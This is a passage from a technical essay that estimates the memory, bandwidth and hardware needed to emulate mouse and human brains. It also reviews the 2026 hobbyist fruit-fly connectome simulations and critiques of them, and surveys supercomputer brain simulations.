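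In the time the card takes to read the eight bytes of one synapse, it could do about 470 operations, but the synapse needs only ten, so the arithmetic units would be idle about 98% of the time. Graphics and AI programs avoid this by using each number many times after fetching it. Training an AI model, for instance, applies the same weight to thousands of examples at once. An emulation of a single brain uses each synapse only once per step before it has to fetch the next one.

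Event-driven code reads a synapse only when a spike reaches it. At one spike per neuron per second, that cuts the traffic a thousandfold, to 1.8 terabytes a second, almost exactly what one card can deliver. If the program also reads and rewrites a voltage and an input current for each neuron every millisecond, 70 million neurons add another 1.1 terabytes a second.

An average rate of one spike a second may also be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues report that energy budgets for the rodent cortex assume an average of four spikes a second. At that rate, the synapses alone need seven terabytes a second of bandwidth, as much as four cards provide.

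So two to five cards could in principle read the data fast enough, but 55 are needed to hold it. Keeping only the synapses in use at the moment on a card wouldn't work, because most neurons fire over a second or so, and the program needs most of the synapses in that time. Firing rates range from less than one spike in a thousand seconds to 50 a second or more, so it would help to keep the busiest neurons' synapses on the card and the rest elsewhere, but one card has room for less than 2% of the total.

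This table applies the same eight bytes per synapse to the other animals.

| Animal | Memory for synapses | RTX 5090 cards to hold them | Data read per second, every synapse each millisecond | Data read per second, only when spikes arrive (one per neuron per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 0.4 gigabytes | 1 | 0.4 terabytes | 0.4 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 1.8 terabytes | 55 | 1.8 petabytes | 1.8 terabytes |
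| Macaque | 160 to 320 terabytes | 5,000 to 10,000 | 160 to 320 petabytes | 160 to 320 terabytes |
| Human | 2 to 4 petabytes | 62,500 to 125,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 petabytes | 2 to 4 petabytes |

One card has more than enough memory to hold a fly brain emulation, and it can read the data fast enough even with the least efficient method. None of the mammal emulations in the table fit on one card, and a card can't read any of them fast enough with that method.

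### Processors have outgrown memory

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to be the easier part. They predicted that a million dollars would buy enough memory for a human spiking network by 2019, and enough processing power between 2019 and 2042.

Since then processors have improved much faster than the memory and links that supply them with data, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processor speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years these rates compound to factors of about 59,000, 110 and 29.

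Memory capacity has also lagged behind computing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer in 2004, had about a quarter of a byte of memory for each FLOP/s of speed. El Capitan, an American machine from 2024, is about 42,400 times faster but has only 540 times the memory. That gives it about 0.003 bytes for each FLOP/s, and the RTX 5090 has 0.0003. The least demanding mouse emulation, with point neurons and synapses that are updated only when spikes arrive, needs about 0.9 bytes for each FLOP/s.

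Zanichelli and colleagues cite two studies that show this mismatch in practice. In 2014, Susanne Kunkel and colleagues found that the links between processors held back simulations of spiking networks. In 2020, Francesco Cremonesi and colleagues found that memory bandwidth and the delay between processors were bottlenecks for every kind of neuron model they studied, from point neurons to models with many compartments. So a more powerful processor may not make an emulation much faster, which is a reason for buyers to look at the memory first.

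### One brain spread over many homes

A thousand gaming PCs with 12 gigabytes of graphics memory each could together hold six emulated mouse brains, and their combined speed would be more than enough. They still could not run one mouse brain in real time, because spikes would have to travel between homes.

Suppose each of the thousand homes simulates 70,000 of the mouse's neurons, which fire once a second on average. Each home then produces 70 spikes every millisecond. A neuron has about 2,900 synapses, so if the program scatters the neurons at random, each spike has to reach about 95% of the other homes. Each home would have to exchange a short message with nearly every other home a thousand times a second. At four bytes per spike, it would receive about 2.1 gigabits a second, more than most home connections can carry.

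A faster connection would solve that problem but wouldn't remove the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so computers further apart than that can't exchange spikes within a millisecond. Every home also has to wait for the slowest message. If that takes 50 milliseconds and some spikes must arrive within one millisecond of brain time, the mouse emulation runs at least 50 times slower than real time. More volunteers would make this worse, since a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a slow connection.

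Supercomputers have the same problem on a much smaller scale. CerebroSim is a simulator for LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen where a message takes about a microsecond to cross one link. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average message in its human-scale network was only 357 bytes, while such links typically need messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed.

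They got round this by using the brain's signal delays. A spike takes longer to travel down a long fibre than a short one, so the program does not have to deliver every spike at once. It can bundle the less urgent ones into larger messages and send them while the processors do other work. The delays in their network ranged from 1 to 354 time steps and averaged 76.

Volunteers could use the same trick if all the fast connections stayed inside one home, but a home computer is too small for that. *SpiNNTools* (2018) describes a standard model of the cortex under one square millimetre of the brain's surface. The model has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, according to *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023). At eight bytes per synapse, a 32-gigabyte card could hold about 13 square millimetres of cortex. Neurons at the edge of that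 patch would have close neighbours on somebody else's computer.

Reliability would also be a problem. When a Folding@home volunteer switches off their PC, the project can send the same work to someone else. If that happened in a brain emulation shared across volunteers' PCs, the whole emulation would stop until another machine with a recent copy of the missing neurons' state took over.

Hobbyists in different places could therefore pool their computers to emulate a mouse brain, in principle, at perhaps a fiftieth or a hundredth of real time. Most of the slowdown comes from the distance between the computers. Messages on a local network take only a fraction of a millisecond, so a club with 55 suitable PCs in one room might get close to real time.

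### Generating synapses instead of storing them

In some models the computer doesn't need to store the synapses. When modellers have no connectome, they usually wire the network at random, following rules about which types of neuron tend to connect and how strongly. The random numbers come from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. The program can therefore use the seed and a neuron's number to regenerate that neuron's synapses each time it fires.

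Eugene Izhikevich used this method in 2005 to run a network with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, a little more than a human brain has, on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Knight and Nowotny later adapted the method to graphics cards, whose arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while data arrives from memory. They tested it on a model of the macaque's visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Storing those synapses at eight bytes each would take 194 gigabytes, about eight times the card's memory.

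According to NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo 'Almost-Unlimited Size' Brain Simulations Using GPUs*, simulating one second of brain activity took 7.7 to 8.4 minutes on a single GPU, about 460 to 500 times slower than real time. That was 35% less time than an earlier run on more than a thousand supercomputer nodes. Knight and Nowotny said people outside academia could now "turn their gaming PC into a supercomputer".

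CerebroSim can do the same. In a test on 0.78% of the brain's regions, Feng and colleagues first removed index entries for neurons with no local targets, which cut memory use to 65% of the original. They then generated the synapses as well, which cut memory use to 21.8% of the original with little effect on the running time.

None of this works for an emulation of a particular animal, because its synapses have to match measured data. Unless the wiring follows some pattern, recording which 2,900 of 70 million neurons a given neuron connects to takes about 16 bits per synapse, even with perfect compression. For the whole mouse that comes to about 440 gigabytes, not counting synapse strengths. A 64-bit seed can produce at most 2<sup>64</sup> different networks, such a tiny fraction of the possible ones that the chance of any matching a real mouse is effectively zero. A seed long enough to specify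 the right network would be as large as the compressed connectome. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise called Izhikevich's network "rather ill suited for brain emulation".

Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, and some types connect more often to certain others. A format that exploits these patterns could use fewer than 16 bits, though how many fewer is unknown. The mouse genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, and most of it has nothing to do with wiring, so chance and experience must account for much of the detail in the wiring.

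Somebody who didn't need to copy a particular mouse might one day be able to generate a workable mouse brain from rules of growth, but nobody knows those rules well enough yet. Such a brain would match no individual, so it would not be an emulation in the strict sense, and it would have no memories. Once the brain began to learn, the program would have to store the changes. CerebroSim regenerates only synapses that never change.

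*A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) presents one way to store connections that neurons make and lose during a run. The framework uses GeNN, as Knight and Nowotny did, but it keeps the connections in memory, along with one bit for every possible pair of neurons. Those bits would fill 2.5 gigabytes for a fly's brain and about 600 terabytes for a mouse's. The mouse figure is far more than the synapses themselves would take, so a mouse emulation would need a different method.

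### Event-driven programs and neuromorphic chips

Event-driven code reduces memory traffic but not the amount of memory needed, and it helps less with neurons than with synapses. A program could also update an integrate-and-fire neuron only when it receives a spike, since a simple formula gives the neuron's voltage at any later moment. But a mouse neuron with 2,900 inputs that each fire once a second would need 2,900 updates a second, nearly three times as many as with a clock that ticks every millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the two methods break even for a neuron with 10,000 inputs and a clock that ticks every 0.1 milliseconds.

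The sensible compromise is to update neurons at every time step and synapses only when a spike occurs. Most software for graphics cards does not yet fully support event-driven code, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, though some packages, such as BrainPy, partly support it.

Neuromorphic chips build the same idea into hardware. They have many small processors that each have their own memory close by and send each other spikes. Data therefore travels less far, and idle parts of the chip use little power. On the first SpiNNaker machine, from the University of Manchester, each processor core simulates a group of point neurons and updates them as spikes come in.

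These machines can have many neurons but relatively few synapses. Hala Point, a system that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, supports 1.15 billion neurons, as many as 16 mice have. But it has room for only 128 billion synapses, fewer than one mouse has. That is 111 synapses per neuron, compared with 2,900 in the mouse. IBM's TrueNorth chip from 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses, or 256 per neuron. Emulating a mouse brain would take about 800 TrueNorth chips to hold the synapses, but only 70 to hold the neurons.

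Private buyers can't easily get neuromorphic machines. Intel has offered its chips mainly to research partners, and SpiNNcloud, a company in Dresden, sells machines with the newer SpiNNaker2 chip to laboratories and businesses. SpiNNaker2 keeps large networks in ordinary memory chips beside the processors, so an owner would still have to buy the 1.8 terabytes of memory needed to emulate a mouse brain. Neuromorphic hardware may eventually make emulations much cheaper to power. For the next few years, though, a hobbyist will probably do better with graphics cards, which can already run the square millimetre of cortex that SpiNNaker was demonstrated on.

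### Shorter numbers, simpler neurons and smaller brains

Eight bytes per synapse is more than necessary. A well-compressed list of targets needs about two bytes per synapse, and each synapse's strength may need less than one. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues at the Salk Institute estimated that synapses in part of a rat's hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which a program could record in five bits. At three bytes per synapse, the mouse emulation would need about 660 gigabytes of memory, or 21 cards instead of 55.

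There is good evidence that leaner storage makes it possible to simulate larger networks if they don't learn. Spice, the simulator in *Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing*, uses half as much memory as two rival programs to record which neurons connect, so it can run such networks at twice the size. The advantage almost vanishes for networks that learn, because the changing state of each synapse takes up most of the memory.

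Rounding is also riskier when numbers change gradually. Suppose a neuron's voltage is one millivolt away from its resting value of −65 and drifts back over about 20 milliseconds. In a step of 0.1 milliseconds, it should move by 0.005 millivolts. The standard 16-bit format can't represent differences smaller than about 0.06 millivolts in that range, so the program rounds the change to zero and the voltage never moves. Small changes in synapse strength can disappear the same way, and then the animal can't learn from them. Programmers can keep the neurons in 32 bits with little extra memory, because there are far fewer neurons than synapses. For learning synapses, they can round up or down at random so that small changes survive on average, but no one has tested whether an animal would learn normally with such noise.

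Another proposal is to replace each detailed neuron with a small artificial neural network trained to imitate it. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London showed in 2021 that a network with five to eight layers could predict, to within about a millisecond, when a detailed cortical neuron model with more than 600 compartments would spike. Two years later, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same neuron model using a more compact design with fewer than 10,000 parameters.

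If the compact learned version uses each parameter once a millisecond, it needs about 20,000 operations per millisecond. The detailed neuron needs more than 700,000, at 1,200 per compartment. The compact version therefore greatly reduces the computation, but only when it replaces a neuron with hundreds of compartments. A five-compartment neuron needs about 6,000 operations, fewer than the compact version.

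Learned substitutes don't save memory either. The program still has to store every synapse, and 10,000 parameters per neuron at four bytes each would take 40 kilobytes, more than the 23 kilobytes for the neuron's synapses, so neurons of the same type would have to share parameters. A substitute is also reliable only in conditions like those in its training data, and could become unreliable if a drug or hormone changed those conditions. It reproduces the timing of a neuron's spikes but not how the membrane produces them, so whether a brain built this way counts as an emulation depends on how much detail someone thinks an emulation needs.

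A hobbyist could also leave out part of the brain, such as the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement. This would remove about 52 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons but probably wouldn't save much memory. The human cerebellum takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. If the mouse's is similar and synapses are roughly in proportion to volume, removing it would save about a tenth of the memory. The emulation would also fall well short of the 90% of neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model. People born without a cerebellum can walk and talk, though usually with difficulty, so a mouse emulation without one might still behave recognisably like a mouse.

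### Running slowly from cheaper memory

A hobbyist who doesn't need the emulation to run in real time can keep the synapses in storage that is larger and slower than a graphics card's memory. If neurons fire once a second, simulating one second of brain activity takes about as long as it takes to read the whole connectome once. At four spikes a second, it takes four times as long.

The table shows this for the mouse, assuming eight bytes per synapse and typical speeds for hardware on sale in 2026. These are best cases because they leave out the neurons themselves and assume the program keeps the memory or drive constantly busy. Real programs would be slower, perhaps by several times.

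| Where the synapses are | Reading speed | Time per second of brain activity, one spike per neuron per second | Four spikes per neuron per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 2 terabytes of main memory, using its own processor | 0.6 terabytes a second | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| The same server, sending the data to one graphics card | 64 gigabytes a second | 28 seconds | 2 minutes |
| One fast 2-terabyte solid-state drive | 14 gigabytes a second | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
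| Hard disk | about 100 scattered reads a second | 8 days | a month |

The graphics card doesn't help in the second row, because the link between it and main memory is much slower than either one. An ordinary desktop PC can't hold two terabytes of main memory, so the first two rows require a server or a large workstation. Memory is the main expense in such a machine.

Surprisingly, a home computer could in principle emulate a mouse brain from a solid-state drive, which many gaming PCs already have. Given the connectome and all the parameters, the emulation could run about 130 to 500 times slower than real time, so an hour of the mouse's life would take between five days and three weeks. Emulating a human brain this way would take 1,000 to 2,000 drives, and enough computers to read them all at once and pass the spikes between them.

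This works best if the synapses never change. Solid-state drives wear out as data is written to them, and makers typically rate a 2-terabyte consumer model for about 1,200 terabytes of writes. If every spike changed the synapses it crossed and the program wrote each change straight to the drive, emulating a mouse whose neurons fired once a second would reach that limit in about 11 minutes of simulated time. To emulate a mouse that learns, the program would need to collect changes in main memory and write them to the drive only occasionally.

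## Which animal brain models do people already run at home?

No mouse connectome exists to load onto such a drive, so the brain models on home computers are of worms and flies. OpenWorm models the roundworm, and Timothy Busbice and other programmers used the worm's wiring to steer a small robot. Zach Rispoli rewrote the code in JavaScript, and Seth Miller turned it into a worm that crawls around a browser window. These models use point neurons that fire at a threshold, though most real worm neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages. In *FlyBrain*, the programmer snedea describes replacing the worm's 302 neurons in Miller's code with a fruit fly's 139,255. The fly version still runs in a browser.

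### A whole fly brain with one fitted number

Most of the home-run flies descend from a model by Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They started from the connectome of a female fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and made every neuron a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Each unit has a voltage v and an input g, which change by two equations:

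dv/dt = (v<sub>0</sub> − v + g) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

The resting voltage v<sub>0</sub> is −52 millivolts. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and does not respond to inputs for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches the next neuron 1.8 milliseconds later and changes that neuron's g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. The change is positive if the first neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory, which the modellers infer from the neurotransmitter it is predicted to release.

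Every neuron in the model has the same resting voltage, threshold and delays. The 0.275 is also the same throughout, and Mineault says the modellers found it by trial and error. With these values, one synapse raises the next neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron fires only if roughly 160 excitatory synapses are active at nearly the same moment. Without outside input, no neuron in the model fires, whereas in a living brain some neurons are always firing.

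Shiu and colleagues switched on selected sensory neurons in the model and recorded which other neurons became active. When they stimulated the neurons that taste sugar or water, the model correctly predicted which cells respond to those tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, then tested this by using light to switch on the same neurons in living flies. Silencing neurons the model had picked out stopped living flies from extending the proboscis (their feeding tube) towards sugar, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. The model also predicted how different tastes interact and traced the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae when something touches them.

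These results are impressive for so crude a model, but feeding and grooming are fairly direct reflexes, and the experimenters chose which neurons to stimulate. John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told The Transmitter that most such models had made predictions about simple functions that scientists already understood. The same article describes less encouraging work by Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin, who found that pairs of cell types in the fly's visual system with partly similar connections did not necessarily respond to similar images.

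A network of this kind runs on an ordinary laptop. In *You drive a fly by firing its real neurons*, Günaydın compared three programs on a machine with Apple's M2 Pro chip. NEST, a standard scientific simulator, ran the fly brain 1.5 times slower than real time, a Rust program 2.2 times slower, and his own browser version four times slower. He found that memory speed, not arithmetic, limited the browser version.

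### Eon's fly gets a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released videos of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives the details and makes much more modest claims.

The fly combines Shiu's brain model with NeuroMechFly, a published model of a fly's body with 87 joints, in a physics simulator. The program repeats the same steps every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. It first turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, so sugar on a leg excites taste neurons and dust excites touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain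 towards the legs and wings. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, and another, oDN1, controls forward speed. Separate software converts these signals into joint movements, and the body's new position changes what the fly senses.

So the wiring helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but controllers trained to imitate real flies coordinate its six legs. Eon's team uses only a handful of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They also attached a model of the visual system, but call its activity "decorative" because it barely affects behaviour. A looming object excites the brain model's escape neurons, but the body has no escape movement to perform. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

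*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, The Verge's article on the videos, found a lot of excitement but little evidence. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a more pointed response, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach an artificial neural network to translate the worm's activity into leg movements. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, so realistic walking doesn't show that the brain model behind it is right.

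Srinivas Turaga of HHMI Janelia made a similar point in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's network was better because the company had not published the specifics. Shiu mostly accepted this. "I think it's fair to say that this is not a full blown copy," he told The Transmitter, and he suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" as better names.

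The comparison with the worm is a little unfair to Eon. The Transmitter reported that the company had also used reinforcement learning to connect the brain to the body, but Eon describes hand-set connections and controllers trained by imitation. A program trained to translate brain activity into movement can find something useful in almost any network's activity. Eon's fly turns only if activity reaches the particular neurons that biologists have linked to turning, and a random network would be less likely to activate them at the right moments. But the fly's walking is not evidence about the connectome, because NeuroMechFly could walk without one. An obvious test would be to shuffle the connections, keep everything else the same, and see whether the fly still finds its food.

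*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how a blogger with no training in neuroscience rebuilt part of the system on a laptop in about three days. The blogger took an already public version of Eon's brain code, attached NeuroMechFly and wrote the rest with AI help. Five seconds of the fly's life took at least ten minutes to compute and render, which is at least 120 times slower than real time. The body and graphics presumably caused most of the slowdown, since the brain alone runs much faster than that on a laptop. The fly walked forward because the program was directly stimulating P9, a neuron that makes flies do so, though the blogger at first thought the fly was choosing to approach sugar. The blogger also tried to make the fly groom itself, but the movements didn't look much like grooming.

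### September 2026

The male fly's map gave hobbyists a nerve cord joined to the brain, which the female brain map lacked. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports 125 million synaptic connections in the male map. By the time the craze began, HHMI Janelia had already announced the map, in October 2025, and version 1.0 had been available to download since 8 June 2026, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). The full connection table is only 1.1 gigabytes.

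Evan Sinclair Smith, the Georgia Tech student, posted his Minecraft fly on 4 September. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the post had millions of views within a day. Developers then applied the fly connectome to parallel parking, bitcoin trading and LinkedIn posts. According to the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, Smith said that he had combined a real wiring diagram with human-designed rules of activity and interaction, and that he had neither uploaded a fly nor simulated a fly's consciousness.

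Doom versions followed within days. In Andrei Apanasik's version, the brightness of pixels on the screen stimulates the fly's neurons. Gizmodo's *Google mapped a fruit fly's brain* (2026) reported that Alex Wormuth built another, DOOMFLY, that translates neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, DOOMFLY stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. Jessica Paquette connected the fly to Super Mario 64, where Mario jumped around and kept bumping into walls.

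It is doubtful that any of these flies learned anything. In *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* (2026), the education writer Stephen Downes summarised one developer's attempt to teach the connectome Pong. The model did not improve, and the developer concluded that a wiring diagram won't automatically work for a task the brain didn't evolve to do.

### How much of the behaviour comes from the wiring?

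*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents the most informative home project, a fly simulation with all 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. It runs on a Windows PC, with a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for a body. It uses Shiu's parameters and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds. The simulation runs at 0.23 times real time on the PC's main processor and at 1.46 times real time on an RTX 3070 Ti, a gaming card that cost $599 when it came out in 2021.

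A model of a fly's nervous system therefore already runs faster than real time on a card well within the $3,000 budget. Updating its 166,700 simple neurons 10,000 times a second takes roughly 20 billion operations per second, about a thousandth of the card's rated speed. Each step takes 70 microseconds, and much of that is probably spent starting the step, so the card may be able to simulate several flies at once.

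Vision was much harder to get working than speed. The rig's builder first fed the camera image to the fly's photoreceptors, as a real eye would. The signal passed one stage and then died out. In a living fly, cells in the early stages pass on smoothly varying voltages, but the model has only spiking neurons, so the cells further along never reached their firing threshold. The neurons that should carry visual information into the central brain fired at 0.9 spikes a second whatever the camera image showed.

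The builder got around this by calculating motion with ordinary image-processing software and injecting the result into the fly's motion-detecting neurons, a few stages further in. The connectome then produced sensible responses. One pattern of motion made the left DNa02 steering neuron fire at 26 spikes a second and the right one at 2. An approaching object made the Giant Fiber, the neuron that triggers escape, fire at 132 spikes a second. These responses are decent evidence that the wiring carries information about behaviour, even when the neurons are all modelled as identical.

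A stranger fault appeared in the parts of the brain that handle smell and memory. Almost any stimulus switched on a loop of about 410 cells, which then fired at 400 spikes a second and never stopped, because model neurons don't fatigue. Shiu's single set of parameters worked well for a few reflexes, but evidently not for the whole nervous system at once.

DOOMFLY and Paquette's Mario fly, whose code is public, send the game image to the early visual stages. According to *Fly Rig Anatomy*, DOOMFLY has to add a constant 12 millivolts of input to cells there. A cell needs only 7 millivolts to reach its threshold, so these cells fire all the time. Even so, the biological outputs that DOOMFLY's developer monitored stayed silent when the fly was shown the game. The Mario fly has extra input and random noise on every neuron. The player's movements in these games probably don't come from the route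 that a fly uses to see and steer.

Günaydın's browser fly shows unusually clearly what comes from the wiring and what comes from added code. It has 139,255 brain neurons from a female fly and 23,188 nerve-cord neurons from a male. No measured connections join the two wiring maps, so the program multiplies each brain neuron's firing rate by a constant and feeds the result to the nerve-cord neuron of the same name. The two networks determine the fly's speed and turning, but a hand-written rhythm moves the legs, and the program slides the body along directly. With the sliding switched off, the fly turns on the spot and gets almost nowhere.

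In the fly's second mode, a neural network that someone else trained controls the legs without using the connectome. The fly covers about 2 centimetres per simulated second in this mode, or 0.07 centimetres without a stabiliser that keeps its body upright. Günaydın had earlier written on his page that "Nothing here is animated by hand", but he later replaced that line with this more candid account.

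snedea's browser fly runs in real time, which Günaydın's does not, but it has only 2.7 million connections instead of about 15 million. That is roughly how many remain after dropping every connection with fewer than five synapses. snedea says that the fly "is not scripted" and looks for food when hungry. But a connectome contains no hunger level, so the hunger must come from added code.

A public Minecraft add-on, apparently separate from Smith's, drops weak connections in the same way. It stores the remaining 6.3 million connections, which contain 90 million synapses, in a 46.6-megabyte file (Pinheiro 2026, *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*). That is about seven bytes per connection, close to the eight bytes per synapse assumed earlier for a mouse. The fly's file is small partly because each entry covers a connection with 14 synapses on average. Most connected pairs of neurons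 in the mouse's cortex share only one or two synapses, so storing one entry per connection would save much less memory there.

### Mineault's critique

Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about AI, published his assessment on 14 September, while the craze was still growing. He was glad to see people playing with real scientific data, but he complained that the videos hid what the connectome contributed.

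In some of the demos, Mineault wrote, the developer trains a flexible program to interpret the connectome's activity. In others, the developer adjusts the connections themselves until the whole network performs the task. Such a network may play the game well, but the fly's wiring is then "beside the point", since another network could have done as well. The developer of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that it had trained heavily on one song and couldn't play others. Mineault concluded that the fly made little use of what it saw. He regards a complete loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem.

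His other objection is that a connectome leaves out values such as the strength and delay of each synapse, which modellers have to guess, take from other studies or fit. Mineault calls simulations that skip the fitting, as Shiu's largely did, "YOLO sims". He does not dismiss them, because Shiu's produced simple behaviours, but he thinks they are a long way from an uploaded fly.

Several of the hobbyists had already conceded much of this. Smith didn't claim to have uploaded anything, and two days before Mineault's post, the builder of the webcam rig had published a diagram showing exactly where the visual signal dies out. The rig also qualifies his conclusion a little. It has a full loop, since the machine's motion sensors feed back into the fly's sense of balance, and the motion signals reach the correct steering neurons through the original wiring. But it bypasses the first stages of vision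 and reduces the leg neurons' activity to a left and a right speed, so it isn't the intact loop Mineault has in mind.

Researchers have begun to test whether the wiring matters by comparing it with scrambled versions. Popular AI describes an October 2026 preprint in which networks with the male fly's wiring outperformed rewired ones on two artificial tasks. Each neuron in the rewired networks kept the same number of connections but had different partners. Another study found no consistent advantage for real wiring on a different task. Neither result shows that a model behaves like a fly. A hobbyist could easily run the same comparison on a Doom fly.

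### Is any of them an emulation?

Several of these models come surprisingly close to meeting the standard for a minimal brain emulation. They include nearly all the neurons, use a measured connectome and simulate activity on the timescale of spikes. The table shows where each falls short.

| Model | Neurons | Wiring | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser worm | All 302 | Whole connectome | All neurons follow the same crude rule, and most real ones don't spike |
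| Shiu and colleagues, also used by Eon Systems | Nearly all of the brain | One female fly | Identical electrical properties in every cell |
| *Fly Rig Anatomy* | All 166,700, with nerve cord | One male fly, 25.6 million connections | Identical cells, and early vision doesn't work |
| Günaydın's browser fly | 162,443, with nerve cord | Two flies joined by hand | Matches no individual, and the cells are identical |
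| Minecraft add-on | 176,422, with nerve cord | 6.3 million stronger connections | Leaves out about a quarter of the synapses |
| snedea's browser fly | 139,255 | 2.7 million stronger connections | Leaves out most connections |

The standard requires a model to represent the diversity of cell types, and the male fly has about 11,700 types. Making some neurons excitatory and others inhibitory captures very little of that diversity. The webcam rig probably comes closest, but its silent visual cells and runaway loop are the kind of faults the requirement is meant to exclude. All six can fairly be called simulations, and Shiu's model and the rig can fairly be called serious attempts at the brain part of an emulation. Improving any of them further requires measurements of what each type of cell does, rather than better hardware.

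### From public data to private use

Smith posted the day after the paper came out, but he may have started earlier, since anyone could have downloaded version 1.0 three months before that. The main obstacle for most people over the summer was probably that they hadn't heard of the data. Once they had, the work took days, because Shiu's method was already public and AI could write much of the code.

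The same could happen with a mouse. The 1.8-terabyte table of its synapses would take about 40 hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection. If a laboratory published such a table with a working set of parameters, hobbyists whose computers had enough memory could probably run the emulation within weeks. A regulator would be unwise to count on a delay of years between a laboratory's first mouse emulation and private copies.

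The flies give much less reason to expect a working recipe for emulating a mouse brain soon. Fly brains vary little between animals, and Mineault notes that their wiring drives much of what flies do, while learning has a larger role in the mammalian cortex. A model that uses one constant for 50 million synapses may be good enough to find a feeding reflex that every fly is born with. But a mouse's memory of where it found food yesterday depends on differences in strength between individual synapses, which a single constant would erase. Eon has said it wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, but its fly emulation doesn't test whether those differences can be recovered from a scan.

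## What have mouse-scale and human-scale simulations required from supercomputers?

Researchers have used some of the world's largest computers to run networks with as many neurons as a mouse's cortex, and others with as many as a human brain. None of these networks copies a particular brain, and nobody has emulated a mouse. Their measured running times can still be compared with the theoretical estimates. The programs use only 1 or 2% of their machines' rated speed, or much less.

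Mouse-scale and human-scale simulations go back about twenty years, to Izhikevich's 2005 network, which took 50 days to simulate one second. In 2007 IBM researchers simulated 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, about the size of one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex, ten times slower than real time. Their 2009 cat-scale network had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, and used 147,456 processors with 144 terabytes of memory. It ran 643 times slower than real time at an average firing rate of one spike per second, and the slowdown rose in proportion to that rate, according to the survey of earlier runs in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Japan's K computer simulated 1.86 billion neurons in 2014, about 2,480 times slower than real time. Five years later it simulated 6 billion, more than a third of the number in the human cortex, as *Large-Scale Simulation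 of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* reports. The slowdown factor fell to 322, partly because neurons in the later network connected according to distance, which reduces the traffic between processors.

### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on 145,728 of the 158,976 nodes, or separate computers, that make up the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side, told the news site GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to compute.

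*Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* describes a model of 10,073 mouse neurons, some with more than 700 compartments. Each simulated second took about two hours, a slowdown factor of 7,200, which is fast for such a detailed model. The supercomputer had a peak speed of 5.16 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but each run must have used only part of it, because the researchers ran more than 100,000 simulations. Run one after another, these would have taken at least 23 years, even if each covered only one simulated second.

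The mouse cortex ran faster because the team put very few neurons on each processor core. Each Fugaku node has 48 cores for computation, according to *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model*, so the average was about 1.3 neurons per core. Adding nodes could hardly have made the simulation faster unless the program split single neurons between cores.

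Arkhipov also said that a whole macaque brain could fit on Fugaku. It might well fit in memory, but if running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of activity in its 6.4 billion neurons would take more than six hours.

### Two networks with as many neurons as a human brain

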